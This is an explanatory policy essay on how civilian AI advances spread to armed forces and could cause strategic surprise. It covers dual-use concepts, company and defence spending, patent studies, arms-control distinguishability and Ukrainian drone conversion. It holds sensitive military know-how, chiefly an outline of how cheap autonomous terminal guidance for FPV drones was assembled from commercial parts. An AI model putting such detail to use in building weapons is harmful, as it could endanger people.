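# Civilian-to-military diffusion of AI and the risk of strategic surprise from commercial programmes

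## The terms and the argument

Civilian-to-military diffusion is the spread of a technology from the companies, universities and hobbyists who develop it to armed forces that later fight with it. Ukrainian troops, for example, used camera quadcopters (small four-rotor drones sold online for about $2,000 or less) to scout and direct artillery, then turned some into light bombers (Michigan Public, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *Learning on the Fly* reports that Ukrainian fighters called their fleet of commercial drones a "mosquito air force" and had drones integrated into their units from the start of the war.

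Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to be taking a similar route. Companies and universities make most of the advances, and armed forces adopt them afterwards. Some analysts infer that a military capability could develop openly inside a commercial programme and still catch a government unprepared. That inference depends on several separate claims and on a few terms that people often use loosely.

### Dual use, spin-off and spin-on

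A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. A definition in the US federal code, quoted by the Potomac Institute, a policy think tank, similarly covers anything "capable of meeting requirements for military and non-military application". Even lorries and screws meet this definition, so a defence planner learns little from knowing that AI is dual-use. It is more useful to know how much work it takes to convert the civilian version into a military one, and how easily an outside observer can tell civilian from military use, a property called distinguishability. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the longer a conversion takes, the more likely it is that other states can tell the difference.

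The phrase has another meaning, which causes some confusion. In the life sciences, "dual-use research" is research that could do great good or great harm, whoever applies it. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) separates this sense from the civil–military one and then adopts it for AI. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, is also closer to the life-sciences sense. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that performs very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A model that could only schedule an army's fuel deliveries would probably fall outside that definition, although its military use is obvious. The definition comes from an executive order that the US government has since revoked. The civil–military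 sense is the relevant one for surprise between states.

Some dual-use technologies are also general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring most of their benefits as other technologies change around them. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out that every general-purpose technology is dual-use but that the reverse does not hold. Aircraft engines, for example, serve both airlines and air forces but do only a few kinds of job. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, as they think plausible, its military effects would appear in logistics, intelligence, planning and factories as well as in weapons, so an observer would have no single weapon to look for.

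Technology moves between civilian and military use in both directions, and *From Spin-Off to Spin-On* (Stowsky, 2005) names both in its title. Spin-off is the movement of technology from military origins to civilian use. The usual example is the internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a network the Pentagon funded. Spin-on is the movement from civilian origins to military use. Examples listed in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) are dynamite, radio and the aeroplane, which civilians developed for less than $1,000 each, outside any government programme, and which all mattered enormously in later wars.

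The same technology can move from military to civilian use and back. Cronin traces the main components of the smartphone to US government programmes, and people now use smartphones to steer drones. But the balance appears to have shifted towards civilian-to-military diffusion. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation* describes a broad consensus that dual-use technology has gained military importance over two decades relative to major weapon systems, partly because those systems now contain so much of it.

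### Invention, diffusion, adoption and advantage

People tend to use "getting" a technology to mean four different things. Invention is the creation of the first working version. Diffusion is the spread of the technology from those who first have it to others. Adoption happens when an armed force begins to use it routinely, with the training, doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) and supply it needs. A force has a military advantage when it can do something that its opponent can neither match nor counter. If both sides adopt the same technology equally well, it may give neither an advantage.

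In many historical cases, one of these came without the next. Cronin writes that Germany began the Second World War as the most technologically advanced combatant but failed to use radar effectively. Its services feuded, parts of the air force disliked radar, and nobody developed a workable doctrine for it. The British had weaker technology but built it into every aspect of their air defence. Winston Churchill credited "operational efficiency rather than novelty of equipment".

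In an earlier example, Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures, which disrupt an enemy's signals, in combat in 1904. Ding and Dafoe argue that Russia still could not take full advantage of military electrification because it had too little electrical industry. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

A military can adopt a technology thoroughly and still get poor results from it. The United States entered the Second World War with a strong fleet of long-range submarines and commanders trained to use them, so by any ordinary test it had adopted the submarine. But the navy had trained those commanders to stay hidden, rely on sonar and attack escorted warships. Their wartime task was to sink fast merchant convoys, which they had to find through the periscope. Cronin cites a count by the political scientist Stephen Rosen in which sonar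 directed only 31 of 4,873 known attacks. In 1942 the navy removed 30 per cent of its submarine commanders for cause.

Adoption capacity is what an armed force needs to adopt an innovation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz divides it into money and organisation. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that a state must be able both to buy or build the technology and to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

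Horowitz also identifies a "demonstration point", from which other states can properly judge an innovation. A *Book Review* of the same work quotes the definition of this point as the first time that a first mover's action makes an innovation's full potential reasonably well known. Horowitz uses "innovation" to mean a major change in how wars are fought, which new equipment may or may not bring about. By that standard, a company's public launch of an impressive AI model demonstrates the model but not what an army could do with it. The problem of warning lies largely in the period between the launch and the demonstration point.

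Keeping the steps apart also clarifies part of the argument over speed. Ding and Dafoe describe an existing view that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards, narrowing gaps in military capability, because private firms dominate these technologies and fixed costs are fairly low. They disagree, and point to the decades that electricity took to spread through the branches of armed forces. The dispute about military power is real, but some of the evidence people cite in it bears on only one step. If a million people download a model in a week, the model has diffused quickly, but the downloads are almost no evidence about adoption.

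### What an AI model is

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction, a classification, a passage of text or an image. Most current models learn the rules they follow from examples, through a method called deep learning, rather than having programmers write them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the method roughly as follows. Data passes through layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and together the weights largely determine the model's output for a given input.

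Training is the process that sets those numbers. The model processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For a leading general-purpose model, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can then train the finished model further on a narrower set of data, such as X-ray images for a hospital or satellite photographs for an intelligence service. This step is called fine-tuning.

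Inference means running a trained model. A user submits a question or an image, and the model computes an answer. A single use takes far less computation than training, but not a trivial amount. Many recent improvements come from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so an actor that has a model but few chips may get less out of it than one with more chips.

So a developer's huge outlay ends up, in large part, as a file of numbers, the model's weights, and control over the model depends largely on who holds that file. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The company can monitor those requests, refuse some of them, update the model or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and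 modify the weights. Meta's Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Users can run such a model on their own machines, fine-tune it for purposes the developer never intended and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its API. Open-weight is also a looser condition than open source, which requires the release of things like the training code as well.

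The difference affects both access and warning. An armed force that relies on a company's service needs the company's continued consent, and the company may be able to see what the force is doing. Neither is true of a force that runs an open-weight model. A thief with stolen weights would be in much the same position, possibly with a more capable model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and it may be open or closed. A model is only one part of a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A military system would need its own components around the model, perhaps including sensors, radios and a weapon.

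### The argument in five premises

Cronin comes closest to stating the whole argument. In a US Army journal, Cronin argued that the United States now faces threats and opportunities from "surprise commercial advances" outside central state control. Cronin also argued that the military must pay closer attention to openly available technologies and who is using them, and that planners should treat technological surprise as inevitable. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises.

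1. AI advances appear first in civilian settings. This is false if military or intelligence laboratories regularly have the important capabilities before companies and universities do.
2. Armed forces can turn these advances to military use. This is false if conversion demands so much special data, hardware and testing that a force would do about as well to start afresh.
3. Falling costs and reproduction by other developers soon put the advances within reach of many actors. This is false if a few rich developers keep a leading capability to themselves for as long as it matters.
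4. A decisive military capability can therefore appear before a state has noticed and responded. This is false if the road from access to usable capability is always long enough, and visible enough, for an attentive state to react in time.
5. A state must therefore observe civilian AI progress. This is false if civilian progress gives no usable sign of what armed forces will do, or if watching the armed forces alone gives equally early warning.

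The fourth premise covers two kinds of event, strategic technological surprise and breakout. Strategic technological surprise is an unexpected technological development that invalidates core planning assumptions and forces a major response. In a breakout, a state moves from permitted or civilian capability to military advantage before its rivals can respond.

Few authors defend all five premises together. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) asserts the second premise, arguing that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in modern AI. Hickey agrees about general models, since a model that can do many things is easier to move from one field to another.

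Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, searched European Union patents from 2008 to 2018 for signs that AI passes from civilian to military use. They examined 2,438 citations made by 724 patents on AI or weapons, and found none that linked the two fields. They concluded that the data did not support the idea that AI finds civilian uses first and military uses later. This should probably lower confidence in the first two premises a little. But there were no citations between the fields in either direction, so the result favours neither a civilian-first nor a military-first account, and armed forces often keep their inventions out of published patents.

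The third and fourth premises are also in some tension. The third is that a capability spreads to many actors, and the fourth is that one actor gains a decisive advantage from it. If everyone can obtain the same model, the threatened state can too. The premises are compatible only if one side adopts the capability much faster than the others or strikes during the short period before it spreads, or if the capability favours attackers even when defenders also have it.

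The fifth premise, unlike the others, is a claim about what a state ought to do, so it needs some reason to think that observation is worth the effort. Apart from any protection against surprise attack, observation might give a government a better understanding of civilian AI and so less reason to over-regulate it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that policymakers who are unsure what AI means for national security may over-regulate to guard against the worst case, for example by blocking publications or restricting researchers' travel.

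## Why AI advances appear first in civilian settings

The claim that AI advances appear first in civilian settings rests mainly on the size of the civilian market. A company that sells a product to hundreds of millions of people can spend far more on improving it than a ministry that buys for one army, because sales repay the research. Kirchhoff (2023) writes in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?* that by 2015 the global consumer market was orders of magnitude larger than the Pentagon's research and purchasing budgets, and that Google and Apple were each worth more than the whole US defence industry. Kirchhoff helped set up the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office and wants it to have more money, so the chapter is partly advocacy, but few people dispute the difference in market size.

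Companies also seem to lead where the market is larger. Kirchhoff counts a commercial lead in 11 of the 14 technology areas that the Pentagon considers critical. The list includes hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, where companies probably don't lead because there are almost no civilian buyers. AI, by contrast, has buyers in nearly every industry.

### Company spending and defence budgets

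The market matters more for AI than for most software because the leading models need so much hardware. According to the research group Epoch AI's running estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Only an organisation expecting very large sales, or a state treating AI as a national project, can keep paying for hardware on this scale.

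Companies have so far paid most of the costs of advancing AI. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably make more than $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The companies are spending partly to meet customer demand. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 per cent in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

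It is less clear whether the investment will be profitable. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over one year. The civilian lead therefore depends partly on investors' patience. If investors lost patience, spending would fall, though the data centres already built would remain.

US defence research budgets are smaller. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, puts its budget for research, development and testing at $143.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $210.4 billion in fiscal 2026. Those sums cover every kind of weapon, from submarines to missile defence. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the same four companies spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before. They spent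 about as much in those three months as the US military's research budget for all of fiscal 2026. The 84 per cent rise implies that they spent roughly $115 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about four-fifths of the defence research budget for all of fiscal 2025.

This comparison is loose. Capital spending covers buildings, chips and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and much of the computing capacity serves paying customers rather than researchers. Most defence research has little to do with AI. Nobody seems to publish like-for-like figures for AI research.

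The Pentagon's AI plans allow a slightly closer comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists a request of $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", less than the $45.2 billion that Microsoft spent on capital in a single quarter. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, puts a multi-year version of the arsenal at $46 billion, about what Microsoft spent in that quarter.

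The defence figures, however, are rising fast. The fiscal 2027 request would lift all defence research to $343.7 billion, up 63 per cent in one year. That total includes most of the $54.6 billion sought for a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Autonomy first had its own budget category only a year earlier, at $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) argues for government-owned AI infrastructure, calling ad hoc purchases of separate chip clusters "fiscally unsustainable".

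Congress may not provide the money. Nearly all of the money for the arsenal and the autonomy group is "mandatory" funding and would need a separate law, and by 3 September 2026 Congress had not passed even the regular defence bills for the year. Company spending is also still growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, about three times the defence research budget even if Congress granted the whole request. But a military that owned tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware could train large models itself, and the civilian lead would then depend more on people and data.

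### Researchers, data and product cycles

Researchers tend to go where the best equipment and the most interesting problems are. Cronin notes that physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi left universities for the Manhattan Project partly because they knew that pioneering nuclear research was happening there. For much of the twentieth century, the US government funded and led the most advanced physics and engineering, so the armed services drew many of the best scientists. Today, researchers who want to train the largest AI models have to join one of the few companies with enough chips.

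Companies also pay technology workers more than the government does, and government rules can make it risky for officials to compete. Kirchhoff describes the case of Mike Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. An employee complained that Brown had used special hiring powers too aggressively to attract and pay technology workers, which was the unit's official mission. The inspector general cleared Brown in September 2022, a week after he had left the unit, but his nomination to run all Pentagon purchasing had already collapsed. This is one case, told by a sympathetic narrator, but it suggests that legal permission to pay well is not always enough for the government to compete.

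The freedom to publish also used to attract scientists to the big technology companies. Scientists build their reputations on published work, which classified programmes restrict. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Leading companies now keep secret much of how they train their best models, so this attraction has probably weakened, and pay and access to chips matter more.

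Mass use gives companies data and feedback. Customers try the product on real tasks, and their complaints, ratings and abandoned attempts show the developer which failures to correct in the next version. An army in peacetime rarely uses its weapons in combat, so it collects few such records. Cronin says companies like Microsoft are ten years ahead of the Pentagon because of their computing power, cloud storage and huge data sets. That number comes from a book co-written by Microsoft's president, so it deserves some caution. The advantage is also limited to things that civilians do, and consumer apps don't, for example, collect sonar recordings of submarines.

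Companies also replace their products faster. In one of the Defense Innovation Unit's first projects, a small team built an app to plan the daily refuelling of aircraft in the air war against Islamic State. Kirchhoff writes that the app took 132 days and $1.5 million, and did what a ten-year, $750 million conventional programme had failed to do. Kirchhoff also writes that the main processor in the F-35 fighter is 800 times slower than commercially available chips.

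Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a computer specified ten years ago would offer about one-fiftieth of the performance per dollar of a new one. Armed forces often have good reasons to fix a design early, such as safety testing and decades of service life, but doing so leaves them with less computing power for the same money.

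### Open and closed technological revolutions

Cronin places this shift in a longer history by dividing technological revolutions into closed and open ones. In a closed revolution, the military sets the requirements and a small elite controls access through secrecy and patents. The resulting arms, such as nuclear weapons and jet fighters, are expensive, rare and hard to build, and they improve in small steps. In an open revolution, commerce drives development and the public can buy the technologies and combine them in ways their inventors never planned. Cronin considers the twentieth century mainly closed and the twenty-first mainly open.

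Cronin dates the change to 1993 and attributes it to deliberate US policy. That February, the Clinton administration published a plan for technology and economic growth, and research funds and tax incentives shifted from defence to civilian industry. The US government opened its maturing information technologies to global commercial development. In Cronin's view, this gave rivals as much access to them as the United States had. The armed forces kept planning around secret, military-controlled systems, and the two policies diverged.

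On this account, the nearest precedent is the late nineteenth century. The public could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware shop or by post, and new magazines explained science to amateurs. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerine in a shed behind his family's home, and Guglielmo Marconi built a radio in an attic. Cronin argues that the naval race between Britain and Germany only partly shaped the First World War. Commercial advances in steel, machine tools, petroleum and explosives also contributed to weapons that the European powers were unprepared for. By analogy, an observer who follows only the AI rivalry between the United States and China would miss much of what is coming.

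The analogy suits small drones better than frontier AI. Only a handful of companies can afford to develop a leading model, and several of them keep the weights secret. This matches Cronin's description of closed technology as expensive, rare and hard to build. Yet the customers are commercial, and almost anyone can use the model through an app. Frontier AI is therefore open in its use but largely closed in its production, and does not fit either of Cronin's types very well. Because production is largely closed, a civilian advance may exist inside a company for months before anyone outside knows of it.

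### The older debate about spin-off

Scholars argued over which way technology moved between the military and civilian economies long before the current AI boom. In *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, Harvey Brooks, Ashton Carter and Gerald Epstein argued that commercial technology had overtaken military technology in many fields. They also disputed the assumption, held by many American officials during the Cold War, that military research would benefit civilian industry through spin-off, which they argued had never been automatic or free.

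Richard Samuels's *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994) examined Japan, where industry and government distinguished much less sharply between civilian and military production. Japanese firms applied skills from civilian manufacturing to weapons, a standard example of spin-on, and officials valued arms production partly for what it taught the rest of industry.

Both books are some evidence against Cronin's date. If commercial technology was already ahead in many fields by 1992, a 1993 policy can only have sped up the change. In Japan, technology also moved strongly from civilian to military use under quite different policies. The size of civilian markets probably explains more of the trend than any decision in Washington. This suggests that no government could easily reverse it by decree.

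Ashton Carter, who co-wrote *Beyond Spinoff*, later tried to act on its argument. Kirchhoff quotes his 2001 forecast that future defence innovations would "largely be derivatives of technology developed and marketed by commercial companies". As defence secretary in 2015, Carter founded the Silicon Valley office that became the Defense Innovation Unit. At about the same time, Xi Jinping announced a policy of "military-civilian fusion", which Kirchhoff describes as giving China's army access to every commercial innovation. The leaders of both countries were evidently acting on something like the first premise.

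### Objections

**States paid for much of the groundwork.** US taxpayers funded GPS and the network that became the internet. Cronin adds that a government grant helped Google's founders develop their search engine, and that the speech technology in Apple's Siri came from a government programme. Kirchhoff says that the Pentagon paid for basic research behind cloud computing and AI, then missed the arrival of both.

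This corrects the common story that private inventors did everything, but most of the premise still holds, because a state can fund early research without being the first to have the finished capability. A state that pays for research does learn about it early, but that advantage may be shrinking. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* shows US military spending on basic research falling from $2.6 billion in 2024 to a proposed $2.1 billion in 2026.

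**Some military AI did not come from civilian technology.** One example is Phalanx, a gun carried by US warships since about 1980 that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human aiming it. *The Role of Civilian Innovation* (Verbruggen, 2019) examines lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. It argues that armed forces find civilian technology harder to obtain and use than people often assume. The civilian and defence industries have different business practices and few social ties, and many civilian engineers refuse military work. Armed forces must also modify what they obtain to meet military standards, and develop for themselves the forms of autonomy that only they need.

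Most of that argument concerns what happens after a civilian advance, so it bears more on the second premise than on the first. Verbruggen accepts that civilian innovation extends what is technically possible and denies only that major advances in autonomous weapons, or their rapid spread, automatically follow. The point about exclusively military applications does narrow the first premise, because there is no reason to expect a company to be the first to solve a task that has no civilian customer unless an armed force pays for the work.

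Some senior Pentagon officials have been more dismissive. Kirchhoff reports that Michael Griffin, a former head of Pentagon research, thought the "real" science and engineering happened in defence laboratories. In November 2022 the Pentagon's chief buyer, Bill LaPlante, said that the "tech bros" were not helping much in Ukraine and that the mass production of serious weapons was what mattered. LaPlante may have been right about shells and rockets, but he was addressing what wins a war of attrition, not where new AI comes from.

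**Schmid and colleagues found no flow from civilian AI to weapons in the patent record.** As noted earlier, this counts only slightly against the premise, because most of the 5,365 patents they took from the official classes for AI-type computing and for weapons and ammunition cited no other patent and dropped out of the count. Among the rest, weapons patents made 1,890 citations and AI patents only 524.

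The researchers then regrouped the German patents by company, in case the official classes had hidden a connection, and again found almost no citations between civilian and defence firms. In three cases a civilian organisation cited a defence company's patent, the reverse of the civilian-to-military flow the premise predicts, but that is too few to mean much. Arms makers mostly built on their own earlier inventions, and the German manufacturer Rheinmetall cited itself 231 times.

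The design could have missed a lot. The weapons classes cover things like guns and ammunition, so software that analyses drone video or plans supply convoys would probably fall outside them. The main comparison also treats every AI patent as civilian, so it could not have revealed an advance that a military laboratory made first. The data stop in June 2018, before the current generation of language models.

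In the second part of their study, Schmid and colleagues analysed 13 public documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both civilian and military units. The documents on military projects put more stress on robustness and accuracy, while those on civilian projects put more on whether people could understand the system's reasoning. Schmid and colleagues do not present the sample as representative, but it points to a route for diffusion that patent citations would miss, since an institute that works for both kinds of customer can carry knowledge from one project to another without citing anything.

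### The premise that survives

The hardest objection to rule out is that secret programmes may be ahead. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it, and the agency kept the work secret until 1997. An intelligence service could conceivably have a similar lead in some part of AI today. But a lead in frontier models would be much harder to hide than a piece of mathematics, because the largest data centres now draw nearly as much power as a million American homes. A secret lead seems more plausible in narrow systems that need special data and little computing power.

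The first premise therefore holds best for general-purpose AI. New capabilities of this kind, and most of the methods and chips behind them, now usually appear first in companies, often building on government-funded research. Military programmes still originate many applications that have no civilian market, and may hold secret leads in some of them. A "civilian" developer here is any developer other than an armed force or intelligence agency, and the public and the developer's own government may learn of its advances much later.

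## How civilian AI is converted to military use

A company's new AI capability affects the military balance only if an armed force can turn it into something useful in war. The second premise is that armed forces can do this more easily than they could develop the capability from scratch. The work ranges from almost none to nearly as much as designing a new weapon, so this section distinguishes four degrees of conversion.

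### Four degrees of conversion

The easiest option is to use a civilian product unchanged. Ukrainian troops scout with the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer quadcopter. They call it the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself and automates much of the flying, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. However, the army has no say in how DJI develops the product.

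A force can also train a civilian model further on military data. In 2022 no commercial product could identify Russian vehicles in drone footage, so a team of Ukrainian volunteers, later part of the defence ministry, labelled video from roadside cameras and trained models on it. Those models lost much of their value when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because drone footage differs from roadside video in angle, resolution and object size. The team then built a large standard dataset and a test set that includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Vetted companies can now train their own models on parts of the dataset inside the ministry's secure system.

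Further training can be quick once the system for it exists. Respeecher, a start-up that made artificial voices for Hollywood, helped adapt AI for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the model.

Another degree of conversion is to build a model into a larger military system. Ukraine's Delta system collects tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day and shows enemy positions on a shared digital map. Models within it rank live drone feeds by how much is happening in them, so analysts watch the busy ones first. People still do most of the classifying. Much of the work in this kind of conversion is connecting the model to cameras, maps and users.

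The most demanding conversion is to redesign the technology for weapons hardware. Several Ukrainian firms sell guidance modules that manufacturers fit to their drones. Each module is smaller than a bar of soap and contains a chip, software and sometimes a camera. One firm, ZIR System, trained its model on open-source data, but fitting its kit to a new drone still takes several weeks to a month.

Other parts of a system can be harder to adapt for military use than the AI. The American company Skydio wrote tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, and people used it to film athletes. Skydio's X2 drone, which followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, did badly in Ukraine because its radio used fixed frequencies that Russian forces could jam. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a replacement that resists jamming. They designed it mainly for commercial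 and public-safety customers, and it has worked much better in the war.

### Distinguishability and arms control

Other states want to know whether a conversion is under way, and how easily they can tell depends on the technology's distinguishability. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, judge it by four attributes:

- the technology's physical properties
- how far its military and civilian versions share a development path
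- whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisably different way
- how fast a state could convert the civilian version

Fast conversion gives outsiders less time to notice, but speed is only one of the four factors. A soldier can quickly hang a grenade from a quadcopter, and anyone who sees it knows its purpose. Ukraine's vehicle-recognition models took far more work, but to an outsider they look like any other model because they are all files of numbers.

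Vaynman and Volpe add a second dimension, integration, which is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When integration is high, inspectors can learn more than they need to verify compliance. An inspector at a nuclear plant finds out little about a country's tanks, but one at a drone factory may discover how many military drones the country could build in a war, along with the company's trade secrets. So low distinguishability increases the need for inspections, while high integration makes states less willing to allow them.

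They examined 24 weapons technologies and found roughly this pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits without on-site inspections | Warships between the wars: limits that each state checked through its own intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, satellites: almost no agreements |

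In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets were easier to tell apart, because the missiles stood in hardened silos while larger space rockets were launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits. Civilian and military satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

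Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category, that of technologies with many uses whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

This prediction goes beyond their evidence, which covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components or enabling technologies. In an online appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but explain that states had little reason to limit such technologies. The lack of treaties on enabling technologies is therefore weak evidence that a treaty on AI could not work.

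Political disputes can also look like technical barriers. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, uses the same framework to explain why the treaty banning biological weapons has no standing inspection regime, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. It adds that talks on inspections also failed because of disputes over biodefence, export controls and commercial confidentiality, although the concern about confidentiality is arguably itself a fear of disclosure.

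### The GPT Dilemma

*The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey wrote at OpenAI, applies this framework to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. GPT here stands for general-purpose technology. The dilemma is that states will want these models throughout their economies, but the same models will strengthen their armed forces, so a rival that sees a country adopt them cannot easily tell whether to feel threatened.

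Hickey mainly argues that fine-tuning can adapt a general-purpose model to a new domain with far less data than the first stage of training needs. A company's customer-support model could become a tool for intelligence analysts, and a medical model could help sort battlefield casualties. By contrast, the narrow model in a self-driving car is of little use outside driving.

How easily military AI can be distinguished from civilian AI also varies with the stage of development. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military hardware. Fine-tuning data is more revealing than other training data. For example, a set of satellite images chosen to show missile launchers leaves little doubt about its purpose. Because military hardware is the easiest to identify, Hickey thinks limits on weapon platforms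 are more practical than limits on models.

Hickey also proposes a conversion rate, which is the percentage gain in military capability divided by the percentage gain in civilian capability that produced it. A 20 per cent civilian gain that produced a 2 per cent military gain would give a rate of 0.1. Nobody seems to have measured the rate, and it isn't obvious what the units would be, so it is more useful as a concept than as a statistic. In 2024 Hickey judged the rate to be low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings, and testing them and retraining staff was expensive. The rate has probably risen since then. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Maven, the US military's targeting system, now includes frontier models.

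The dilemma applies well to planning, intelligence analysis and weapons research, which are close to what office workers and scientists already do with the models that frontier companies sell. It applies less well to drones, as Hickey acknowledges. Drones need quick spatial judgement from a small onboard computer, and they use different models.

### A drone that holds its target

The best-documented conversion of civilian AI to military use is in drones. Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out the radio signal with noise within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot often loses control just before impact.

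Ukrainian firms built self-guiding drones by combining parts of largely civilian origin. The quadcopter is cheap and agile and carries a camera. A commercial chip does the computing on board, so the drone can keep working without a radio link. An object-detection model picks out the vehicle in the image, and other software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

In a typical attack, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and flips a switch. The software takes over while the drone is still outside the jammer's range and completes the approach even if the link to the pilot is lost.

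Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most of the algorithms came from free open-source models. Thirteen months earlier, this kind of guidance had been unworkable on small, cheap drones, and Russia had apparently abandoned a similar feature on its Lancet drone. A country under bombardment therefore went from promises to working weapons in about a year. Small firms probably would not have done as well starting from scratch, so this is good evidence for the second premise.

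Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, points out that American weapons have recognised targets and guided themselves through the final approach for decades. Civilian parts made this capability cheap enough to put on an expendable drone. A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law cost $50 to $100 according to the CSIS study and $300 according to Steckler's.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that a force needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second finding is probably not independent of the first, because a force would need about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 per cent success rate and between one and two at 75 per cent. The study relies heavily on interviews with people who make or use the drones. CSIS also reports that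 highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent without the software, so they would gain less from it.

The software will usually get a drone to a tank but can't reliably strike the weak part of its armour, so hitting the target is a loose standard of success. Fog, rain, smoke and decoys still cause errors. More basic judgements, such as whether a vehicle is already wrecked or a person is a combatant, remain difficult.

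Human pilots therefore still do much of the flying. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that they flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. By August, Ukraine was making growing use of drones that can finish an attack after losing contact, according to *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. This forecast comes from a government with a strong interest in the subject, but the trend towards greater autonomy is clear enough.

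Fibre-optic control is a low-tech alternative to AI for drones that face jamming. Steckler notes that a growing number of Ukrainian drones are connected to their pilots by trailing fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect.

### Technical limits on small devices

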